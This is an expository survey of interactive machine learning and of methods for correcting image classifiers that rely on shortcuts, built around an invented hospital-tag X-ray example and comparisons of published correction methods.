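# Interactive machine learning and whether it shows that a model has learned what people intended

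## What interactive machine learning is and what it tries to check

Interactive machine learning is a way of training a model in which a person repeatedly inspects the model, gives it feedback and sees the updated model soon afterward, often within seconds. The person usually knows the subject but not the mathematics. For example, a biologist labels stretches of animal video until a program recognizes the behavior she studies, or a musician moves an arm in front of a camera until the movements produce the sounds he wants. The intended concept is the distinction the person wants the model to draw, such as whether an X-ray shows disease. A model can give right answers for reasons unrelated to that concept, and it is not obvious that watching the model learn and correcting it at every step will reveal those reasons.

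*Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes an example of the older, slower way of working, in which machine-learning specialists grouped protein structures for a team of biochemists. The specialists computed a grouping and met with the biochemists, who objected that two proteins did not belong together or that a group was too small. The specialists then recomputed everything before the next meeting. Later algorithms let people try many groupings in one sitting. Amershi and colleagues call the updates in such a system rapid, focused and incremental. The model changes immediately, in one respect and by a small amount, so that the person can connect the change with what she just did. *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning* (Dudley and Kristensson, 2018) describes the same process as a tight loop of "set-and-check" in which the user is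 the main driver.

### One cycle in Crayons

The phrase goes back at least to *Interactive machine learning* (2001), by Ware and colleagues, which proposed that users build classifiers (models that sort inputs into classes) themselves instead of handing their data to an automatic procedure. Later writers treat Crayons, a program that Fails and Olsen presented in *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* (2003), as the founding example. It was for designers who wanted a camera to follow a hand or a laser spot but knew nothing about image processing.

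To train a classifier that picks out a hand, the designer loads some pictures, creates one crayon for skin and another for background, and paints a few strokes of each. For every pixel, Crayons computes about 175 numbers that describe its color and the colors around it. It then trains a decision tree by finding the number and cut-off that best separate the painted skin from the painted background, dividing the pixels there, and repeating the search within each part. The aim was to finish in one to three seconds. Crayons then shows how the tree classified every pixel as a translucent layer over the picture, and the designer looks for mistakes. In Fails and Olsen's example, the first tree assigned too much of the picture to the background. The designer painted more skin over the missed parts, and the next tree caught most of the hand but also some of the wall behind it, which one more round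 of painting fixed.

To save time, Crayons looked for cut-offs only in the middle fifth of each numeric feature's values, which gives a decision tree that learns less well from the same examples. Fails and Olsen accepted this because a designer who sees the result quickly can also correct it quickly. They gave four tasks to five briefly trained users, who worked until the classifier agreed with a careful pixel-by-pixel labeling on 98% of pixels. Identifying the laser spot took 39 seconds on average, and identifying skin, the hardest task, took 5 minutes and 20 seconds. Users who painted less between checks of the result finished sooner.

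Fails and Olsen acknowledge that five users are very few. A more important limitation here is that the careful labeling covered the training images, so the 98% measures agreement on pictures the user was looking at while painting. This fits their stated goal for the classifier, which was "not to predict the designer's intent into new situations" but to reflect it in concrete examples. (Their companion paper of the same year, *Interactive Machine Learning*, does ask for a classifier that generalizes well.) If the tracker fails on a new picture, the designer adds the picture and paints on it. This approach is sensible for a hand tracker, because anyone can see its failures at a glance, but less so for a program that reads X-rays, whose failures may go unnoticed until the patient returns. Crayons also gave users no indication of when they were done. A later thesis from the same university, *Guided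 Interactive Machine Learning*, tried to address this with an estimate of accuracy.

### Who chooses the examples

*Human-in-the-loop machine learning* (Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two neighboring fields that also involve a person by who is in control. In active learning, the algorithm is in control. It picks an unlabeled example, often the one it is least certain about, and asks the person for the label. This reduces the number of labels needed, but Amershi and colleagues report that people dislike it. In one experiment by Cakmak and colleagues, people teaching a robot found its constant questions annoying, and some said they "turn their brain off" or lost track of what they were teaching. A person who has lost track of what they were teaching is in no position to judge what the model learned.

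In machine teaching, a person plans how to teach a model. *Machine Teaching* (Simard, Amershi and colleagues, 2017) uses the term broadly, for any research that makes the human teacher more productive. It models the work on debugging a program, with the teacher repeatedly inspecting, editing the knowledge (labels or features), training, and testing. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) uses the term more narrowly, for a mathematical problem in which a teacher who already knows the target model looks for the smallest set of training examples that will lead a given learning algorithm to it.

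A simple case shows how much the choice of examples matters. Numbers between 0 and 1 are labeled negative below some threshold and positive above it, and the learner has to locate the threshold to within 0.001. With randomly drawn examples, it needs about 1,000, because the average gap between neighboring examples is roughly one divided by the number of examples. An active learner, which chooses the numbers it asks about, needs about 10 questions because each answer halves the interval that could contain the threshold. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples, one just below it and one just above.

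The teacher must also know how the learner learns. Suppose the lesson is a straight line through the origin, *y* = *θx*, and the teacher shows one point exactly on it. A learner that uses ordinary least squares recovers *θ*. A learner that also penalizes steep slopes, with weight *λ*, arrives at *θx*²/(*x*² + *λ*), which is too shallow even though the example was correct. To teach this learner the right slope, the teacher has to show a point *λθ*/*x* above the line.

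Interactive machine learning sits between the two. The person leads, though the system may suggest what to look at next. Nobody assumes that she could write down the target in advance, and often she could not. Simard and colleagues give the example of someone who labels web pages about gardening, includes botanical gardens, and later decides that they do not belong. The model can also influence the person's goals. Amershi and colleagues describe music students who trained their own gesture-controlled instruments and in some cases changed their goals to fit what the system could do. So when teacher and model agree at the end of a session, it may be partly because the teacher changed her goal to suit the model.

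### The hospital tag

An invented example shows the central difficulty precisely. Half of a hospital's X-ray patients are ill. A printed tag appears on the images of 95% of the ill patients and 5% of the healthy ones, perhaps because one ward uses a different machine. One model uses only the tag, classifying tagged patients as ill and the rest as healthy. Another model detects the disease itself and is right 90% of the time, with or without a tag. The results for 2,000 patients are as follows.

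| Patients | Number | Tag model right | Disease model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, with tag | 950 | 950 | 855 |
| Ill, no tag | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Healthy, with tag | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Healthy, no tag | 950 | 950 | 855 |
| All | 2,000 | 1,900 (95%) | 1,800 (90%) |

The tag is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended concept. The model that relies on it scores better on the usual measure, which is accuracy on a test set of images from the same hospital that the developers held back during training. Testing on held-back images guards against a model that has merely memorized its training images, but not against one that relies on the tag, because the tag accompanies illness just as often in the held-back images. A larger test set would not help. With 10,000 images, the score would be uncertain by about 0.2 percentage points, which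 would only confirm that the tag model scores 95%.

If both models are then used at a hospital that has no tags, the tag model calls everyone healthy and is right for half the patients, while the disease model still scores 90%. A difference like this between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on is called a distribution shift, and no one could foresee it from the overall scores at the first hospital.

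A model with access to both clues can be most accurate when it uses only one. Suppose each clue is a yes or no, and the two err independently among the ill and among the healthy. A tag is 19 times as common among the ill as among the healthy (95% against 5%), while a positive disease finding is only 9 times as common (90% against 10%). When the two clues disagree, the tag is more likely to be right, at odds of 19 to 9. The most accurate rule therefore always follows the tag and ignores the disease, and training that rewards accuracy can arrive at this rule without malfunctioning.

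The tag model is wrong about all 100 patients in the middle rows of the table, which reveals that it relies on the tag. But someone would notice this only if they thought to sort the patients by tag. If every ill patient had the tag and no healthy patient did, those rows would be empty, and no way of sorting the first hospital's images could tell the models apart.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a close parallel in real hospital data. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, they trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured success by AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. When they selected patients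 so that pneumonia was equally common in both systems, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from those systems and 0.732 on patients from a third system in Indiana. When they made pneumonia 99 times as common at Mount Sinai as at NIH, the score on new patients from those two systems rose to 0.899, while the score in Indiana fell to 0.641. The network had evidently learned to tell which system an image came from and used that to predict pneumonia. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its scores are rough, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is far too wide to be explained by the small sample.

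Another way to check for a known shortcut is to compare a model's scores on images with and without it. A collapsed lung is often treated with a chest drain, which shows up on the X-ray, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, cite an earlier network that scored 0.940 on images with drains and only 0.770 on images without. In their own study of MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical reports, the gap was small (0.840 against 0.812), but the pattern of the model's confidence from layer to layer still suggested a shortcut. The comparison also depends on accurate labels. They inspected five images in this data by eye, and in three of them found a drain that the automatic labels had missed.

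### What a person may be shown

Crayons showed users only its predictions. A user could see that it had classified a patch of wall as skin, but had to guess why. Much of the later work therefore adds explanations of what a prediction is based on. An early example is EluciDebug, an email sorter that shows which words it relies on and lets users change their weights. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four kinds of explanation.

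An attribution map, or saliency map, scores each part of the input by its influence on the prediction. On an X-ray it looks like a heat map, and for the tag model the highest scores should be on the tag. Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognize the hospital system an X-ray came from, and its maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. A map can show that the lung influenced a prediction, but not which property of the lung mattered.

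Another approach is to show the training examples that most influenced a prediction, such as three earlier patients who led the model to classify a new patient as ill. For the tag model, this could badly mislead a radiologist. The three earlier patients would all have tags, but 95% of tagged patients are ill, so the radiologist would probably see three pairs of diseased lungs and accept the explanation.

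Rules summarize a whole model instead of a single prediction. A rule such as "If there is a tag, then ill" would show in one line that the model relies on the tag and has not learned what people intended. It is difficult to find a rule that is short enough to read and still true of a network with millions of parameters.

Concept scores report how much a prediction depends on something a person has a name for, such as "tag" or "fluid in the lung". A well-known way to compute them is TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018. To test the concept "tag", a person collects some images with tags and a random set of other images, and runs them all through the network. At one chosen inner layer the network turns each image *x* into a long list of numbers, *f*(*x*). A simple linear classifier learns to separate the lists of the tagged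 images from the rest, and the direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing toward the tagged side, is the concept's vector *v*. Next comes the test proper. For each image of an ill patient, TCAV computes whether a small step from *f*(*x*) in the direction *v* would raise the network's score for "ill". If *h* is the part of the network that turns the inner layer into that score, the quantity is the slope

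*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*,

and the TCAV score is the share of ill patients' images for which *S*(*x*) is positive. The whole procedure is then repeated with different random sets, and a concept counts only if its scores differ reliably from the 0.5 that a meaningless direction would give.

The score should be near 1 for the tag model. However, the score measures how often the slope is positive, not how steep it is, so a weak but consistent influence can score as high as a dominant one. Also, if the person collects her tagged images carelessly, nearly all will show ill patients, and the vector will point toward illness as much as toward tags. She therefore also needs tagged images of healthy patients.

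TCAV also tests only the concepts that someone has named. Other methods start from a long list of candidates and rank them. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a model that classified chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. One of the top-ranked concepts was "wiring", which meant pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. The model was picking up signs that a doctor had already been worried about the patient.

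### Plausible and faithful explanations

All of this helps only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it shows what the model's prediction really depends on. An explanation is plausible if it agrees with what a person would point to, and it can have either property without the other. If the tag model comes with a heat map that highlights the lungs, the map is plausible but unfaithful, and the radiologist will approve a model that she ought to reject. A map that highlights the tag is implausible but faithful, and it lets her see that the model relies on the tag.

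A person can judge plausibility by looking at the map and comparing it with her own idea of where disease shows, but the map alone doesn't show whether it reflects how the model made its prediction. To check faithfulness, she has to change the model or its input, for instance by covering the tag and seeing whether the prediction changes. Teso and colleagues' principles of good design include giving faithful and complete explanations and not overwhelming the user, and they concede that these are in tension. An explanation short enough to take in leaves something out, and the missing part may include the shortcut.

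### Detecting, correcting, confirming

Any interactive system raises the question of whether people can detect that a model has learned an unintended concept, correct it, and confirm that the correction worked.

People can miss a shortcut even when it is visible in the images. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency-room images from its ward images without error. They noticed only after going through the images by hand that the two departments used machines from different makers, and that one set of images was stored with its colors inverted. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) warns that people cannot see some shortcuts. Teso and colleagues hold that ordinary evaluation does not easily reveal a model's dependence on shortcuts without explanations, which is true when the test set comes from the same hospital as the training data. However,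 the Indiana figures show that testing on patients from elsewhere can expose this dependence without explanations.

Correction is awkward in the tag example because the labels are already right, so a radiologist who confirms them adds nothing. She can add exceptions, meaning ill patients without tags and healthy patients with them. By the arithmetic above, 112 more of these, split evenly between the two groups, would make the disease finding a better guide than the tag, but she would have to go through some 2,240 new patients to find them. Making the tag worthless as a clue would take 1,800 exceptions. She would also have to know that tags were the problem. Explanatory interactive learning instead lets her correct the explanation directly, by marking the tag as irrelevant and training the model not to use it. But other parts of the image can reveal the same information. In Zech and colleagues'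 images, the metal token was only the most visible clue to the source. On average, 36 of the 49 regions into which they divided an NIH image were each enough to identify its source with at least 95% certainty, so a network that can no longer use the token could still use other regions.

Test accuracy, the usual measure, is misleading when checking whether the correction worked. A successful correction makes the model rely on signs of the disease instead of the tag, which lowers its test accuracy at the first hospital from 95% to 90%. A developer who watches only that number will conclude that the radiologist made the model worse, and may well undo her work.

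## Tests of correcting neural networks through their explanations

When a radiologist marks a hospital tag as irrelevant, researchers have to convert her mark into a form that a training algorithm can use. They have mostly done this in two ways. One is to add a penalty for depending on the marked region to the quantity that training minimizes. The other is to add training images in which the marked region no longer correlates with the label.

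### A penalty on the marked region

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed the penalty against which most later work compares itself. Training a network means adjusting its weights to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible. Their loss is

*L* = − Σₙ Σₖ *y*ₙₖ log *p*ₙₖ + *λ*₁ Σₙ Σⱼ ( *A*ₙⱼ · ∂/∂*x*ₙⱼ Σₖ log *p*ₙₖ )² + *λ*₂ Σᵢ *θ*ᵢ²

where *n* runs over the images, *k* over the classes and *j* over the pixels. The first term is the ordinary prediction loss. The network gives image *n* the probability *p*ₙₖ of belonging to class *k*, *y*ₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and the term is small when the correct classes get high probabilities. The second term carries the correction. *A*ₙⱼ is 1 if the user marked pixel *j* of image *n* as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative beside it, called the input gradient, measures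 how much the network's log probabilities would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Squaring and adding these gradients inside the mask gives a number that grows with the network's sensitivity to the marked pixels. The last term is a common device that keeps all the network's weights *θ*ᵢ small.

A model with only two inputs is simple enough to solve by hand. Let *d* be +1 if the lungs look diseased and −1 if not, let *t* be +1 with a tag and −1 without, and let the model call a patient ill when the score *ad* + *bt* is positive. The gradient of this score with respect to the tag is just *b*, so marking the tag adds a penalty of *λb*². In the invented hospital, the tag matches the diagnosis in 95% of patients and the disease finding matches it in 90%. If training minimizes the average squared error plus the penalty (squared error is easier to solve than logarithms), the best weights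 are

*b* = 0.324 / (0.4816 + *λ*) and *a* = 0.8 − 0.72*b*.

| Penalty *λ* | Tag weight *b* | Disease weight *a* | Accuracy at the first hospital | Accuracy where nobody has a tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 95% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 95% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 90% | 90% |

The penalty discourages the model from using the tag, and the model still has to predict the labels, so the disease weight rises even though the penalty doesn't involve the lungs. The two weights cross at a *λ* of about 0.2, and above that value the model follows the lungs whenever the two clues disagree.

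The example works this well because the lungs are the only clue besides the tag. If all the tagged images and no others also had a dark border, and the radiologist marked only the tag, training could move the whole weight of 0.67 from the tag to the border. The penalty would fall to zero, but every prediction would stay the same. This seems a realistic worry, because in Zech and colleagues' X-rays, most regions of an image were enough to identify its source.

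Ross and colleagues shrank gradients in the wrong places instead of enlarging them in the right ones, because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be. They also chose a penalty over deleting the marked pixels, since people's masks can be imprecise. Images without a mask add nothing to the penalty, so users don't have to mark every image.

Researchers usually choose *λ*₁ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-back data. In the table above, this method would select no penalty if the held-back images came from the first hospital. Ross and colleagues recommend raising *λ*₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about equally large, which requires no data free of the shortcut. Far beyond that point, the prediction loss has little effect on training and their network does no better than guessing.

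Their best-known test, Decoy MNIST, uses a standard collection of small handwritten digits. They added a gray square of 4 by 4 pixels to a random corner of each image. In the training images, the square's shade depended on the digit (255 for a 0, 230 for a 1, and so on down to 30 for a 9), while in the test images it was random. An ordinary network trained and tested on images without squares reached 96% accuracy on the test images. When trained on the images with squares, it scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. When they marked the squares and added the penalty, test accuracy returned to the level of the network trained without squares.

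A second dataset paired flower measurements with tumor measurements so that the species of flower indicated the diagnosis. Without the penalty, accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when Ross and colleagues removed the flower measurements from the test data. With the penalty, it stayed almost the same.

In a third test, each image of colored pixels obeyed both of two rules or neither: the four corners matched, and the three pixels in the top middle all differed. The labels therefore could not show which rule was intended, and the network always learned the corner rule. Masking the corners made it switch to the other rule. This took masks on about 1,000 of some 20,000 images, or on only 50 when every small batch of training images included some masked ones. With a moderate penalty or a moderate number of masks, the network used a mix of the two rules.

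Ross and colleagues also tried a method that does not require masks from a user. They trained one network, masked the inputs it had relied on most, trained a second network with a penalty for relying on those inputs, and repeated the process, leaving an expert to choose among the resulting networks. On Decoy MNIST, the second network ignored the squares well enough to recover the original accuracy, although by the last round some networks had begun to use them again. The method is attractive for a user who does not know what the shortcut is, but she still has to recognize the right network.

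### Copies with the marked region changed

*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019) introduced the second approach with a method called CAIPI, which adds an explanation to each step of active learning. CAIPI explains a prediction using LIME, a program that hides various parts of the input, records how the prediction changes, and fits a short weighted sum that approximates the model's predictions near that input. The loop works as follows:

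1. Train the model on the labeled examples.
2. Pick an unlabeled example, typically one about which the model is uncertain.
3. Predict its label and compute an explanation.
4. Show the person the example, the prediction and the explanation.
5. Take the correct label from the person and, if the prediction was right but the explanation wrong, a list of the parts that should not have counted.
6. For each part on the list, make *c* copies of the example with that part altered and the label unchanged.
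7. Add the example and its copies to the labeled set, and return to step 1 until the budget runs out or the model is good enough.

Suppose the loop picks an ill patient with a tag. The tag model predicts "ill", and LIME puts most of the weight on the tag. The radiologist confirms the label and marks the tag. With *c* = 3, the system makes three copies of the image, switches the tag on or off at random in each, and labels all three "ill". Any copy without the tag shows an ill patient without a tag, the kind of exception she would otherwise have to search for. Just over 250 copies made this way, spread evenly over ill and healthy patients, would make the disease finding a better guide than the tag. She would need to mark 84 images to produce them, whereas she would have to go through about 2,240 new patients to find enough natural exceptions.

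Teso and Kersting allow the system to replace the marked part with a random value, a fixed alternative, or the value from another example of the same class. The last option would fail here because 95% of the other ill patients have tags, so nearly every copy would still have one.

For a linear classifier, Teso and Kersting show that the copies push toward the same result as a penalty. If two copies of an image differ only in the tag, have the same label, and both lie exactly at the minimum distance that the classifier keeps from its boundary, their scores must be equal, so *ad* + *b* = *ad* − *b*, and *b* is zero. Unlike the gradient penalty, the copies work with any kind of model, including those without gradients. A longer version of the work, *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), suggests penalizing input gradients instead where the model allows it.

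Teso and Kersting added the same gray squares to Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. Without correction, a network scored 48% on test images with random squares. Adding one altered copy of each training image raised this to 82%, and adding five raised it to 86%. The gradient penalty reached 85%. With the copies, accuracy on the training images fell from 98% to between 92% and 94%, as expected when a model stops using a shortcut that helped on those images.

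That test skipped the loop and corrected every training image at once. Teso and Kersting did run the loop on the images with two rules, using two versions of a linear classifier. Corrections hardly affected the version that tends to spread its weight over many features, but they clearly moved the version that sets most weights to zero toward whichever rule the corrections supported. A correct explanation from the user is therefore not enough if the model is not strongly biased toward simple rules.

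### The user as a program

In these tests of correction, the "user" was a program, not a person. It knew where the experimenters had planted the shortcut and marked exactly that place. Teso and Kersting state that they assume the corrections are correct and complete, but that real ones may be neither, especially when they come from people who are not experts. Ross and colleagues inspected the explanations themselves to confirm that they revealed the gray squares, so the only people who checked already knew the squares were there.

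This design has several advantages. A program can mark 60,000 images overnight, while a person taking ten seconds an image would need about 167 hours. The program also marks them the same way each time, so two methods receive identical feedback and any difference in the results comes from the methods. Planting the shortcut lets the experimenters build a test set in which it is useless, and accuracy on that set directly measures whether the model still depends on it.

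The design tests whether a model can absorb a correction once somebody has found the problem and described it perfectly, but not whether anyone would have noticed the shortcut. It also provides a way to confirm that the correction worked. The radiologist cannot do this, because she has no test set from which someone has removed the tag's connection with illness. Failure under these conditions counts seriously against a method, but success is little evidence of how the method would do with a real user.

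### Friedrich and colleagues' comparison

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes all methods for correcting models through their explanations as combinations of four modules. Select chooses the examples, Explain computes an explanation, Obtain collects the user's feedback, and Revise changes the model. The paper then compares six methods, all with randomly selected examples and masks as feedback.

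RRR is Ross and colleagues' penalty. RRR-G applies a similar penalty to Grad-CAM, a coarser heat map taken from a late layer of an image network. It comes from a study of plant disease, *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020). RBR uses influence functions, which estimate how training examples affect the model. CDEP uses a technique that splits a prediction into the part due to the marked region and the part due to everything else. HINT rewards the network for relying on the right region instead of penalizing it for relying on the wrong one. CE stands for counterexamples, the altered copies used in CAIPI.

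The tests used images of digits and clothing with gray squares added as a shortcut, and ISIC19, a collection of about 21,000 photographs of skin lesions. ISIC19 already had a shortcut, because colored patches appear beside some of the benign lesions. The table gives accuracy on digit and clothing test images with random squares, and on skin photographs without patches.

| Method | Digits | Clothing | Skin lesions |
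|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| RRR | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| RRR-G | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| RBR | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
| HINT | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
| CE | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |
| Trained without any squares | 98.8% | 89.1% | – |

Every method removed most of the damage on the digits. Only RRR, RBR and CE came close to removing it on the clothing. HINT removed none of it there, perhaps because rewarding a network for using the shirt doesn't stop it from also using the square. No method improved accuracy on the skin lesions.

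Friedrich and colleagues therefore added a measure of "wrong reasons", the share of the marked region in which the explanation's score exceeds a threshold. On the skin lesions, RRR cut this share by half, from 33% to 17%, when explanations were computed from input gradients. The researchers took this as evidence that the correction was useful even without a gain in accuracy. In their supplementary results, however, the uncorrected network scored 93.0% on a test set whose benign lesions had patches and 88.4% on one without them. After correction with RRR, it scored 94.2% and 88.1%. The gap had widened, so the model evidently still used the patches, and explanations can look better without the model having improved. The corrected model's heat maps also revealed a shortcut that they had not known about, the dark corners of some photographs.

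In the main comparison, every training image came with a mask. When Friedrich and colleagues supplied masks for only a random selection of images, RRR needed a few dozen to stop the model from relying on the squares. A person could draw that many masks in about ten minutes. Training with counterexamples required considerably more masks, because each counterexample only adds one image to tens of thousands.

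They also varied the quality of the masks. When the masks covered only half of each square, RRR still gained 19.6 percentage points on the digits, compared with 19.9 with full masks. Counterexamples gained 6.7 points instead of 20.0, because the half of the square that isn't randomized still reveals the answer. This matters because real users are likely to mark regions roughly.

A mask over a patch of background that touches neither the digit nor the square should have no effect. With CDEP, such a mask raised accuracy on the digits by 17.8 points, almost as much as the correct mask did (18.2), so CDEP was not following the user's correction. A comparison that used only correct masks would have counted CDEP as a success.

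The results should be discounted because Friedrich and colleagues used the test set, in which the shortcut was useless, to choose the strength of each penalty. They tried values from 0.01 to 1,000,000 and kept the one with the highest test accuracy. The best values for HINT were 1,000 on the digits and 0.1 on the clothing, so a user could hardly have guessed them. CE has no such setting, which is a practical advantage that the accuracy table does not reflect.

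In another experiment, they trained a network normally for 50 passes through the data before switching on the correction. This is closer to practice, where someone discovers a shortcut in a finished model. The network recovered with every method except CDEP and RBR, although with RRR its accuracy first dropped sharply.

The methods were also slow for interactive use. Training on the digits took 96 seconds without correction, 178 with counterexamples, 492 with RRR and 1,009 with RBR, whereas Crayons was designed to retrain within a few seconds. The experiments test the correction step of interactive machine learning, but no users took part in the loop.

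### Comparisons since 2025

Work from 2025 and 2026 has changed the assessment of both approaches. One weakness of the original penalty is that it controls the gradient only at the training images. Suppose a network's response to a tag is 3*t*² − 2*t*³, where *t* is 0 without a tag and 1 with one. The slope is zero at both values, so the penalty is zero, yet adding a tag still raises the response from 0 to 1.

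In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) replace the gradient at each image with the largest gradient nearby as the marked pixels vary. In the example, the steep stretch between 0 and 1 would count. Finding the true maximum is infeasible for a large network, so they approximate it in three ways: by random sampling, by a search that climbs toward steeper gradients, and by interval arithmetic, which carries ranges of values through the network and gives a guaranteed upper limit.

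Ghitu and colleagues report accuracy on the group of images where the model does worst, as well as the average over groups. The tag model would score zero on its worst group. On Decoy MNIST, worst-group accuracy was 22% without correction, 85% with the original penalty and 95% with the interval version. On a set of skin lesions, the figures were 52%, 63% and 72%, and random sampling reached 78%. The original penalty lowered average accuracy on these lesions from 82% to 73% while raising worst-group accuracy, which may help explain why Friedrich and colleagues, who measured overall accuracy, saw no benefit on similar images. Ghitu and colleagues also find that masks on a fifth of the training images can be enough.

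Step 2 of CAIPI has also been questioned. A loop that asks about uncertain examples may miss the ones that most need correcting, because a model that relies on a shortcut is often confident. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (2026) applies explanation feedback to networks that classify graphs (points joined by links). On one of its datasets, choosing examples by their explanations worked better than choosing them by their predictions for every type of network. Correcting a chosen set of under 20% of the training data worked nearly as well as correcting all of it, though GraphSAGE, a common type of network, gained no clear benefit from explanation feedback.

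Friedrich and colleagues found the gradient penalty at least as good as counterexamples on the clothing images, and far more efficient. But the latest comparison, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026), found that changing the data worked better, raising average accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points, compared with at most 1.6 for constraining explanations.

Newer methods also make better counterexamples. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) use an image generator to alter a picture just enough to change the classifier's output. If the classifier relied on a tag to identify ill patients, the generator would erase the tag from an ill patient's picture. A radiologist who compares the two pictures sees that the lungs are still diseased, so the new picture is added to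 the training data with the label "ill". She does not have to draw a mask or know beforehand that tags are a problem. The method, called CFKD, works even when the shortcut accompanies the label in every training image, because the generator creates the missing exceptions.

Bender and colleagues tested CFKD on five datasets, four of them with 1,000 training images and a strong shortcut. They averaged accuracy over four groups, defined by class and by whether the shortcut was present. On this measure, the tag model would score 50% and the disease model 90%. On synthetic images of squares, CFKD raised the score from 51% to 95%, while the best competing method, which penalizes dependence on a named concept, reached 79%. On microscope images of ovarian follicles, where size is a natural shortcut for stage of growth, CFKD raised the score from 66% to 84%, and the competing method reached 80%. The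 competing method scored slightly higher than CFKD on images of breast cancer tissue, 81% to 79%.

CFKD was at a disadvantage because the rival methods had perfect information about which images contained the shortcut. But in most experiments, the "teacher" judging CFKD's pictures was another network, trained on data without the planted shortcut. A developer who had such a network could use it instead of correcting the flawed one. In one smaller test, on the squares with a weaker shortcut, Bender and colleagues used a human teacher. The model improved, though less than with the network as teacher. When the teacher answered at random, the model's accuracy fell to chance. The generator mattered as much as the teacher, since with an older one the scores on the squares and the cancer images did not improve at all.

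Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several of these methods again under harsher conditions. They found that methods based on explanations generally did better than those without, and that CFKD was the most consistent. Both helped develop CFKD, so this is not independent confirmation. More usefully, they tested the methods without the convenient data that earlier studies used for tuning. In most of their datasets, the shortcut matched the label in up to 98% of images, in the validation set as well as in training. With 200 validation images, the rarest group had only two images, so a method's measured accuracy on that group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. They conclude that choosing settings on such data is unreliable.

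CFKD partly avoids this problem. Bender and colleagues track how often the teacher agrees that an altered picture has changed class, rather than accuracy on the validation labels. If a model still relies on the tag, it will keep producing pictures of ill patients with the tag erased, and the teacher will keep rejecting them. The check can expose only shortcuts that the generator can alter and the teacher can recognize.

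## Tests of whether a corrected explanation means a corrected model

A radiologist who has marked the hospital tag as irrelevant and retrained the model will probably look at a new attribution map. If the map highlighted the tag before and highlights the lungs now, she will conclude that the model has come to rely on the lungs. This inference is weaker than it would be without the correction, because the correction may have trained the network to produce this kind of map. She would then see it whether or not the model's predictions had changed. Dembinsky and colleagues compare the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people aim at it.

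In one such case, the gradient penalty improved the maps for skin lesions while the model still used the colored patches. Scoring a map against a human's mask doesn't show whether the model has been corrected either. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such a score conflates plausibility with faithfulness, and that a map can match the mask perfectly while the model relies on something outside it.

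### How a network can satisfy a penalty and keep its shortcut

The gradient penalty controls only the slope at the training images, so a network can satisfy it and still change its output when a tag disappears. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, illustrate this with a small network that has two input features and should ignore the second. After training with the penalty, the boundary between the classes was nearly vertical at every training point, so a small change in the second feature had almost no effect there. The boundary curved between those points, so a larger change could still move an input across it. It straightened only when training also kept all the network's weights small, which makes the whole function smoother.

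A similar result can be proved for Gaussian processes, a family of functions that statisticians fit to data. Even if the slope along the shortcut is zero at every training point, the prediction can still change in proportion to the change in the shortcut. Suppressing this requires forcing the function to be very smooth, which also weakens its response to the features it should use.

The penalty can also fall because the network has become less sensitive to everything. Heo and colleagues trained networks on pictures that were half digit and half decoy, where the decoy gave away the label. With the gradient penalty, the typical gradient on the decoy half was tiny, about 0.002, but it was still 26% as large as the gradient on the digit half. With interval training, which requires the right answer over a range of decoy values, the decoy gradient was nearly 3,000 times larger, but only 5% as large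 as the digit gradient. The first network therefore looks better when judged by raw gradients but worse when judged by proportions. When the decoys no longer matched the digits, the network trained with the gradient penalty scored 72.5% and the one with interval training scored 68.1%. Training with both methods together gave 96.9%.

Even a faithful map can mislead when two cues occupy the same place. Suppose one ward's scanner produces slightly darker images, and most of the ill patients come from that ward. The darker tone covers the lungs too, so a model that uses only the tone over the lungs would produce a faithful and plausible map without having learned anything about disease. Bender and colleagues note that attribution maps can miss a model's sensitivity to color, size or position, and cannot highlight something that is absent. This last limitation matters for the tag model, which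 classifies a patient as healthy because there is no tag.

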